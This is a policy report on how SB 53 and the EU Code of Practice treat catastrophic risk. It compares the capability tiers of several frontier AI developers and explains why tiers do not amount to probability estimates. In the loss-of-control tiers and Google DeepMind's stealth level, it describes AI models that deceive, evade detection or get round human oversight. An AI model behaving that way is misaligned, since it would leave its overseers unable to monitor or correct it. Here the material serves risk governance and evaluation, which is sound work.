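# How frontier AI developers express risk levels under California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

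## What the two regimes ask developers to say about risk

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, publish assessments of how dangerous their new models could be. The assessments cover large dangers, like a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks with nobody in control of it. Developers first published these assessments voluntarily, but since 2025 two sets of rules have governed what the largest developers should cover in them.

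California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document from July 2025. Developers that follow the Code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk" and the Code with "systemic risk"; this report uses "severe risk" for both where the difference does not matter. Under both regimes, developers assess and report on such risk, but neither regime requires them to give a numerical probability of catastrophe.

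### Risk as probability and severity

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) refers back to that definition in its chapter on safety and security. People can express either part very precisely or very loosely.

Suppose a family wants to know how worried it should be about water in its basement. A neighbour who has lived on the street for decades calls the risk "moderate". That is a qualitative estimate; when a developer gives one for a model, it is a verbal rating. A surveyor fills in a form instead. She scores the likelihood of a flood at 2 out of 5 and the damage at 4 out of 5, and multiplies them to get 8 out of 25. Her estimate is semi-quantitative. The digits help her rank one basement against another, but an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4, because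 nobody has shown that the steps on her scale are equally far apart. An insurer with flood records puts the chance of a flood at 2% a year and the repair bill at €20,000. The insurer's estimate is quantitative, and it is the only one of these on which arithmetic means anything:

0.02 × €20,000 = €400 of expected loss a year.

A worn washing-machine hose with a 20% yearly chance of causing €2,000 of damage has the same expected yearly loss of €400. The family may still fear the flood more, because it could not raise €20,000 at short notice. Multiplying probability by severity loses that difference, which is a reason to report the two separately or to give a probability distribution, meaning a chance for each possible size of loss.

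A probability also needs a period and a set of conditions. A 2% chance each year grows to about 33% over twenty years (1 − 0.98²⁰), so the family needs to know what period a figure of 2% covers. They also need to know whether the insurer assumed a working pump. The risk before any safeguard is the inherent risk, and the risk that remains with the pump running is the residual risk. For an AI model, filters that block dangerous answers are a safeguard like the pump.

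Finally, the family may know that its basement lies below the river's high-water mark. This fact about what the river can do is relevant to the risk, and may be the most useful single thing to know about the house, but the family can't learn from it how often the river will rise that far. Both regimes rely heavily on similar facts about what a model can do.

### SB 53: thresholds for capabilities, summaries of assessments

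SB 53 centers on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or engaging without meaningful human oversight in conduct that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. The definition excludes harm from information that was publicly accessible anyway.

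The statute quantifies the severity of a risk but not its probability. The phrase "foreseeable and material" presumably excludes far-fetched chances, but it sets no minimum probability. Two careful lawyers could read the definition and disagree about whether a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of fifty deaths is material.

Section 22757.12, which Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces in full, sets out the duties to write about this risk. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. The second subject comes closest to a measure of risk. It covers the thresholds the developer uses to judge "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer may, but need not, use several tiers of thresholds. Other subjects include the safeguards that follow from the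 assessments, the use of outside assessors, the review of assessments before a decision to deploy, and risk from the developer's internal use of its models.

The threshold clause concerns a model's capabilities, and only the word "could" links them to actual harm. A developer can satisfy it by describing the point at which a model would be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, without estimating how many novices would try or how many would succeed. The developer also chooses its own thresholds.

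The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. The statute allows developers to include all this in a larger document, such as a system card or model card, the long technical descriptions that many developers were already publishing with their models.

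Section 22757.12 does not use the words "probability" or "likelihood", and it sets no scale, unit or template for assessment results. A developer could comply by summarising its assessment as a paragraph of prose that ends in "low", a table of test scores, or a percentage. This is odd because the legislature's findings at the head of the act call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The operative text makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardise how developers report risk. The act is more prescriptive about reports of critical safety incidents, which under section 22757.13 must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use of a model was involved.

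The omission looks deliberate given the history. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill on the same models, and then convened a working group whose report became the basis for SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than its predecessor, a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to achieve safety. Ziosi (2026) makes the case for that approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by a group of writers led by Scott Singer. Ziosi argues that developers hold much of the technical expertise and that AI changes so fast that early prescriptions may entrench bad methods, so the state should let companies design their own risk practices, make them disclose the evidence, and build up the means to check it. The same report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices California makes as it implements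 the law. Ziosi's argument is a fair defence of leaving the method open, but a weaker one of leaving the format open, since a state that wants to collect evidence across companies has an interest in being able to compare it.

Two further provisions may affect how developers choose to express risk, though nothing in the statute shows that the drafters intended this. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A large developer must also comply with the framework it has published. A critic can test a figure such as "less than 1 in 10,000 a year" more easily than the word "low", and an enforcer can more easily hold a company to a precise threshold. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer "low", although the good-faith exemption ought to protect an honest number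 that turns out wrong.

### The Code: an estimate in any adequate format

The Code goes further than SB 53 on paper because it requires developers to estimate probability. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risk, which the AI Act ties to the most advanced general-purpose models and to effects that can spread at scale, without setting a threshold for deaths or dollar losses. Every signatory of the chapter must assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in SB 53's definition.

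For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could come about and gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and expert interviews. After testing the model, it traces the pathways from the model to the harm, a step the Code calls risk modelling. Finally, under Measure 3.4, signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm".

The next sentences of the measure loosen the requirement considerably. An estimate may take the form of a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and may be qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative. Samwald and colleagues attach three examples:

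- a qualitative score, which is a single word such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a qualitative matrix, such as "probability: unlikely" against "impact: high";
- a quantitative matrix, with "X-Y%" against "X-Y EUR damage".

These formats give readers different amounts of information. The quantitative matrix gives a range for both probability and severity, which readers can compare with another developer's ranges. The qualitative matrix also keeps the two separate, but a developer may use "unlikely" to mean one in ten while a reader takes it to mean one in a million. A single word such as "moderate" combines probability and severity, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it means an improbable disaster or a probable nuisance. The Code nevertheless offers this format as an example.

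Measure 3.4 also requires risk estimation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code's glossary places beyond best practice. This standard is more naturally read as applying to the analysis, not to how the result is expressed. A developer may write "moderate", but must have reached that estimate by the best available method and must justify it to the regulator. It could be argued that a single word no longer meets the standard if some developer or academic group can produce credible probabilities, but the measure's own examples include a single word. How much the standard constrains developers depends on how closely the regulator examines their estimates.

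Measure 4.1 governs how a developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, and probability has an even smaller role here. For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The tiers "may additionally incorporate" the model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways), risk estimates or other metrics. For other systemic risks, a developer may use a different criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

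The Code therefore requires developers to estimate risk, but it does not require them to include risk estimates in their criteria for what is acceptable. This is understandable, because a developer can test whether a model solves a virology problem, while no test measures the chance that somebody will start an epidemic with its help. The drawback is that a developer can accept a risk without setting a limit on its probability. For example, a developer might define three tiers for biological risk, find through testing that a new model falls in the middle tier, and estimate the risk under Measure 3.4 as "unlikely" and "high". It must take that estimate into account, apply a safety margin, and justify its view that the risk is acceptable. It does not have to show that "unlikely" falls below the maximum probability of harm it would tolerate, because it does not have to name a maximum. Measure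 1.1 calls for forecasts, but only of when a developer's models will pass the next tier.

The results of this work go into the Model Report, which a signatory sends to the EU AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. Under Measure 7.3, the developer reports its risk estimates and justifies them. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning after testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. These correspond roughly to residual and inherent risk. The developer also includes all test results relevant to understanding the risks, an explanation of how it scored the tests, and at least five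 random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official can use this material to challenge a rating of "moderate", even if the developer never expressed the rating as a number.

### Public documents and confidential filings

Most people never see a Model Report. The two regimes differ in which documents developers publish and which they give to the authorities, and this limits what anyone can infer from a published system card.

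| Document | Rule | What it covers on risk | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | SB 53 | Approach to capability thresholds, assessments and safeguards | The public, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | SB 53 | Summaries of assessments and their results | The public, apart from redactions |
| Internal-use summary | SB 53 | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services |
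| Safety and Security Framework | EU Code | Tiers, acceptance criteria and the reasons for them | The AI Office in full; the public at most in summary |
| Model Report | EU Code | Risk estimates, test results and the case for proceeding | The AI Office in full; the public at most in summary |

California's confidential channel is narrow. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, such as the use of an unreleased model for the company's own research. The Office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the filings are exempt from the state's public records law. Section 22757.12 provides for no similar confidential report on models on general release, so whatever the developer leaves out of the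 summaries in its transparency report stays inside the company.

A developer may also redact its SB 53 documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, so readers can often tell that something is missing. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

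The Code, by contrast, requires fuller disclosure to the regulator than to the public. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to their Safety and Security Framework within five business days of confirming it internally. They must submit the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. A developer in good standing may take up to 15 business days longer if it files an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and the measure does not require them to mark what they removed. They need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one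 that has already passed a full assessment. A public summary must contain "high-level descriptions" of the results, which hardly requires developers to include the estimate from Measure 3.4.

A developer may therefore have reported a probability in a filing in Brussels or, for risks from internal use of its models, in Sacramento, without publishing it. It may also never have estimated one, because the Code also accepts a risk level expressed in words in the filing. Readers who find no probability of harm in a system card cannot conclude that the developer never worked one out.

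The regulator's task is difficult even with full access. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* argues that the current requirements leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk, document it and communicate it to the AI Office. According to GovAI, evaluations are hard to compare across companies because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. This criticism concerns only biological risk, but the freedom of format in Measure 3.4 applies to every systemic risk in the Code.

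### Who is covered, and since when

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DWT, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", which is a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The duties on risk apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with a frontier model must still publish a transparency report, but the report needs only basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and doesn't have to summarize catastrophic risk.

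New York's RAISE Act, passed after SB 53, also requires published frameworks, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with legislation of this type. Within California, SB 53 was still the only law that bound frontier developers on these matters in mid-November 2026, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Two newer Californian acts deal with independent verifiers and auditors of AI, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. On 18 November, the state government's recommendations included baseline standards set by the state instead of the companies, and mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations have not changed the law.

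In the EU the binding duties come from the AI Act, and the Code is one way to meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The day before, Euronews reported the first signatures and Meta's announcement that it would not sign (*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025).

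The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and the Commission updates the list as it confirms signatures. xAI is listed separately because it signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter contains the rules on severe risk, so xAI has made the same commitments as a full signatory on everything discussed here. Fewer than 21 companies owe a Model Report, because the chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, and many of the signatories are smaller or more specialised firms.

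Meta is still subject to EU law despite refusing to sign the Code. A non-signatory with a systemic-risk model has to show by other means that it assesses and mitigates the risk, and GovAI notes that the Code informs how the Commission judges those means. California's SB 53 applies whether or not a developer signs the Code. Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, so SB 53 applies to it in full once it trains a model above the computing threshold.

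The EU obligations have applied since August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them on model providers until 2 August 2026. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later. Enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead on schedule. The enforcement team has 36 people, which is few for checking the reasoning behind every developer's ratings. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to models, and providers face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

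The Office used the new powers within weeks. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties to assess and mitigate risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to the news site Euractiv that the Commission had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

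## Capability tiers used in place of risk estimates

Both regimes let developers choose how to express a risk estimate. Both also call for thresholds based on what a model can do, and the EU Code makes measurable ones compulsory for its four main risks. Most of the large developers have built their frameworks around such thresholds. They write short descriptions of dangerous things a model might be able to do, usually in ascending order, and then judge which description a new model fits. These descriptions are capability tiers, which OpenAI calls risk tiers, Google DeepMind calls capability levels and Meta calls risk thresholds. A tier describes an ability, so estimating how probable a harm is takes a further step, which the frameworks mostly omit.

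### From a scenario to a finding

A developer starts work on a tier by describing how harm could occur. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, advises companies that assess cyber risk to specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. For example, a scenario might describe a five-person gang that locks companies' data and demands a ransom. The gang can already buy malicious software and rent servers, but only two of its members can break into a well-run corporate network, so it successfully attacks about one company a month.

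The developer then looks for the points in the story where an AI model would be necessary or would give the attacker a large advantage. The gang is short of skilled intruders, so a model that broke into networks by itself would let it attack fifty companies at once, while one that wrote better ransom notes would change little.

Next, the developer reduces the scenario to the capabilities a model would need. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels as the "minimal set of capabilities" with which a model could cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. If the set is minimal, a model that lacks any part of it can't cause the harm by that path. Having the whole set means that a model could cause the harm, but doesn't show how likely it is to do so. Tiers are therefore much better at showing that a risk is small than at showing how large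 it is. Even showing that a risk is small depends on the developer having thought of all the important paths.

The second cyber tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* fits the gang in the story well, though it is worded more generally. It covers a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing whatever keeps them from scaling up. (Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from a model beyond what they could do without it.) The model might run whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets, or it might automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

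Nobody can test for this directly, because doing so would be a crime. OpenAI runs automated tests as proxies and decides beforehand what performance would indicate that a model may have reached a new tier. For the gang's tier, a proxy might be a practice network that the model has to break into, or old software with known flaws. OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule a tier out, but that passing them doesn't establish that the model has reached it. It also considers other evidence, such as red-teaming (attempts by human experts to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model), expert consultations and costly evaluations by third parties. The determination reflects a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the test methods were.

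OpenAI treats a model's performance in a given test as a lower bound on what it may do in the world, since better software and techniques may draw out more later. This makes it hard to rule out a tier, because a lower bound can't exclude a higher value. If a model breaks into three out of ten practice networks, and six would indicate the tier, the result rules the tier out only if nobody will find a way to double the score. The developer has to leave a margin for this and judge how large it should be.

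OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is cautious, but it makes the tier label ambiguous on its own. "Tier 2" may mean that experts saw the model do what the tier describes, or that they couldn't rule out that it could.

### OpenAI's nine tiers

OpenAI published its framework on 28 May 2026 with both regimes in mind. It is the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) calls its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and describes the new document as applying the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. There are three tiers for each of three kinds of risk:

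| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help on a par with public resources, or material technical help to live operations that use known methods | Substantial uplift to small organisations, through automated attacks or automated discovery and use of vulnerabilities | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
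| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat through connected equipment |
| Loss of control | Handles complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evades many kinds of detection | Outdoes the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't reliably detect or exclude evasion of control |

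Even a model in the lowest cyber tier may give real help to attacks in progress, and OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations. Many modest attacks could together do great damage, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude most of it because the definition covers only harm from a single incident.

In the second CBRN tier, OpenAI measures the novice's gain against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the baseline from rising as models improve. If developers compared each model with the previous year's models, every release might count as a small step and none would ever reach the tier. But the tier doesn't measure how much danger a particular release adds. If ten models on the market already give novices the same help, an eleventh is also in Tier 2, even though its release adds little danger.

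The order of the CBRN tiers also contains an unstated judgement about risk. Tier 2 covers helping the many novices with existing threats, while one of the two routes into Tier 3 covers helping the few experts with new ones. Ranking the expert route higher makes sense if a new agent would be deadly enough to outweigh the smaller number of people able to make it. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how many people would attack and how much harm would follow, and capability tiers are supposed to make estimating those quantities unnecessary.

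None of the CBRN tiers covers help with a nuclear or radiological weapon. OpenAI prioritizes biology because of its higher potential severity. It argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that materials and equipment are also serious barriers.

OpenAI regards the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI systems that improve AI. Each tier combines skill at long tasks with skill at deception, but a model could have the first without the second. If a model matched an expert engineer but monitors caught it every time it misbehaved, it would be too capable for Tier 1 and too easy to catch for Tier 2.

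OpenAI publishes no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after deployment may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand. The Code requires tiers for manipulation too, so the full framework OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more than its public summary.

### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated 17 April 2026, has five Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, two so far, for harm that is "significant" but not severe.

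| Level | Type | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Critical | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| CBRN uplift | Tracked | Helps the same actors enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Critical | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
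| Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Critical | Changes beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings, with added harm on the same scale |
| Machine learning R&D acceleration level 1 | Critical | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Machine learning R&D automation level 1 | Critical | Can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same total cost |
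| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Understands its situation and gets round basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control |

Three of these definitions refer to "expected harm", which ordinarily means probability multiplied by severity, like the €400 a year for the flooded basement. Read literally, they are risk thresholds. To tell whether a model had reached the cyber level, Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI, which depends on how many attackers there are and how often they succeed. However, Google DeepMind doesn't specify how much harm counts as severe. Its most direct evidence comes from "early warning evaluations", which measure dangerous capabilities. Somebody at the company has to use judgement to infer expected harm from those capabilities, and the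 framework gives no method for doing so.

The line between the two CBRN levels is similarly unclear. In a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member points out that the levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google DeepMind doesn't explain how these differ in practice. The reviewer still welcomes the tracked levels because they bring risks under management earlier.

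The same reviewer calls the definition of the stealth level "notably vague" and can't tell which tests would decide whether a model had reached it, although this is arguably the most important tracked level to get right. A tier defined by what a company "cannot rule out" is also odd, because it depends on the company's tests as well as on the model. Two developers with identical models could reach different findings if one had better tests for ruling out the danger.

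The acceleration level is also unusual because a model reaches it only after it "has been used" to speed up AI development. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers alter their frameworks, quotes an earlier version that also covered models that could have this effect and gave a doubling of the pace as an example. Google DeepMind has a reasonable argument for using its own experience here, since it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research. With misuse, an outsider might put in more effort than the company puts into testing.

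Each critical level also has an alert threshold. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release to outsiders, and repeats the assessment for later versions only if they have become capable enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. A model could therefore pass a critical level between full assessments. The alert threshold is set slightly below the critical level so that the company gets a warning first. Suppose experts think a critical level corresponds to about 80 points on some test, and models typically gain 10 points between assessments. An alert at 65 leaves room for another 10-point gain plus a 5-point margin, while an alert at 78 would probably come too late.

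The placement of the alert thus depends on a forecast of progress, and Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. When a model sets off the alert, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but it may also change the alert threshold if the risk remains acceptable and the critical level is still far off. Changing the threshold is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but a company could also do it because the alert was inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies because the framework gives no values for the thresholds. Developers vary in the buffers they leave between evaluations and thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

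Tracked levels and alert thresholds both come before a critical level. A model at a tracked level already poses a lesser danger that needs managing, while a model at an alert threshold is getting close to a greater danger and may not yet pose a lesser one.

### Anthropic's compliance framework and its revisions

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, first issued on 19 December 2025, covers SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, is separate and remains voluntary. In announcing the framework, Anthropic describes a "tiered system for evaluating model capabilities" covering cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control.

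The changelog reproduced by Zhu shows that Anthropic has changed these tiers three times since. In March 2026 it revised the tiers for all four of the Code's compulsory risks and introduced what it called nascent tiers for harmful manipulation. In June it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, as well as Tier 2 for sabotage and loss of control, which concerns automating AI research. In July it changed that Tier 2 again to match the latest Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic mostly justified the March and June changes by saying that the new wording followed the threats more closely.

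Frequent revision makes findings hard to compare, though it may well be a sign of care, given how fast the models change. If Anthropic had placed one model below Tier 2 in May and its successor below Tier 2 in August, the two findings would refer to different thresholds. Readers could not work out how far the threshold had moved, because Anthropic removed the three earlier texts from the site that hosts the framework, as Zhu notes, and only the list of changes remains.

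In May 2025, the CBRN-3 threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy covered models able to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting, making or using CBRN weapons. These people are much like the novices in OpenAI's second CBRN tier. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that developers were converging on a threshold based on help to non-experts. Anthropic also decided to apply stronger protections to its next model before determining that they were necessary, partly to be ready and partly to start refining them early. As with OpenAI's cautious findings, a reader who saw only the protections might wrongly conclude that the model had shown the dangerous ability.

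Since version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic has set out a table of capability thresholds and the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt at each one. Anthropic's reason is that overall catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. For the same reason, one company's tier finding for a model can't show the total danger to the public, which comes from all the models on offer.

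### Other developers

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, shows most explicitly how a developer derives capability tiers from threat scenarios. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes in three areas (chemical and biological, cyber, and loss of control), writes threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome, and identifies the capabilities that would enable each scenario. The scenarios distinguish state from non-state attackers and skilled from unskilled ones. Meta then places a model at one of three thresholds (critical, high, or moderate and lower) according to how much the model would contribute to carrying out a scenario. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the threshold based on tests that typically use a version of the model without safeguards.

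Meta tries to address the lower-bound problem by assessing models "with maximum elicitation in mind" to capture the upper bound of the risk. It picks a reference class of comparable models, tracks the new model against them, and adds tests as abilities appear, so it has no fixed set of tests. Meta uses similar words for risk before and after safeguards, so readers have to check whether "moderate" describes what the model could contribute without safeguards or the risk that remains once they work.

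xAI, now part of SpaceX, has moved away from definite thresholds. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which took effect with SB 53, promised quantitative thresholds for malicious use and loss of control. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June, the company writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk, but it sets out no tiers. The sentence is identical, word for word, to one in OpenAI's framework of a month earlier, where it refers to tiers that the reader can look up. xAI also undertakes to estimate the probability and severity of harm, though it concedes that the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict directly.

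Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out a process to identify highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge, and leaves less capable models to the company's general AI governance. According to Zhu, Amazon has published only one version of its framework, in February 2025, so its published thresholds predate both SB 53 and the Code.

Mistral has signed the Code but is not among the twelve developers whose published frameworks Zhu collected. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also counts twelve developers with such policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office a framework with tiers, but outsiders may never see them.

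### Whether tiers estimate or quantify risk

OpenAI states in its framework that it currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for cyber, CBRN and loss-of-control risks. It also says that it estimates systemic risks using risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable". These statements are hard to reconcile because the tiers give no information about probability beyond the general idea that more capable models make harm more likely. They do give some information about severity, since a new pathogen is presumably worse than a known one.

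The Code treats estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it as separate steps, and tiers belong to the second. If a developer also uses a tier as its risk estimate, it has no separate estimate to judge against the tier, and it hasn't stated how likely the harm is.

The Code allows qualitative estimates, so an official might accept OpenAI's "Tier 2" as one if OpenAI explained in the accompanying text what the tier implied for probability. The framework is also a public summary, and the Model Report may contain a separate estimate. OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so it presumably assesses probability at some stage.

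OpenAI's approach also resembles what outside specialists have recommended. METR (2025) drafted a template for frameworks under the Code. The template lists four steps for each risk: define tiers by capability, describe the safeguards required at each tier, explain how to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and estimate when models may reach higher tiers, which is the only estimate on the list.

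OpenAI also says that its cyber and CBRN tiers quantify capabilities. It describes the cyber tiers as a system that "seeks to quantify model capabilities" and incorporates risk estimates and other metrics. For loss of control, it claims only to describe capabilities. But none of the nine tier descriptions contains a score, rate or range, and the only number besides the tier numbers is the year 2021. OpenAI distinguishes one tier from the next with words such as "substantial", "meaningful" and "many".

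The claim is more plausible if it refers to the proxy tests, for which OpenAI sets performance levels in advance. In that case, the tests are quantitative and the tiers summarize in words what the tests are for. Even then, OpenAI would have quantified the model's capabilities rather than the risk. The tier numbers only rank models, and Tier 2 in cyber is not necessarily equivalent to Tier 2 in biology.

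OpenAI probably chose the phrase about risk estimates and other metrics with compliance in mind, since it closely follows Measure 4.1, which allows developers to add these to their tiers. The tier descriptions don't show where any risk estimate is used.

Other developers have made their thresholds less numerical over time. Zhu traced 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds across successive frameworks from seven developers, and found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds. For example, Google DeepMind dropped its example of a doubled pace, and xAI dropped its limit on a test of dishonesty. For 60 of the 69 changes, developers had published some account of their revisions. The account did not fully identify the change in 60% of those cases, and did not mention it at all in 18%.

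### What a tier leaves out

To get from a tier to an amount of risk, one would need to know how many people will seriously attempt the harm in a year (*N*), their chance of success without the model (*p*₀) and with it (*p*₁), and the harm from a success (*H*). The expected extra harm per year is then

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*.

A developer could reasonably place a model in the same capability tier under assumptions that imply very different levels of risk. Consider a model that gives novices meaningful help with a known pathogen, using invented figures. If five people a year attempt an attack, the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%, and each success kills 200 people, the expected toll is 5 × 0.02 × 200 = 20 additional deaths a year. If a hundred people try, their chance rises from 1% to 11%, and each success kills 2,000, the expected toll is 100 × 0.10 × 2,000 = 20,000, which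 is a thousand times higher.

A tier gives information about only one term in this formula, the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀, and that information is indirect. Tests can show that novices do better on a laboratory task when a model helps them, but an actual attacker also needs materials, money, secrecy and persistence, and may fail for reasons that no test covers. The terms also affect one another. If a model makes an attack much easier, more people may try it, so *N* could rise along with *p*₁.

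Developers could instead define the levels by risk. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper from a policy research institute, proposed levels of absolute risk above a baseline, such as a 0.01 percentage-point (one in ten thousand) chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. The example would still need to specify the period that the probability covers. Levels like this would make risks comparable between biology and cyber, and between developers. They would also force companies to say openly how much risk they think the public should bear.

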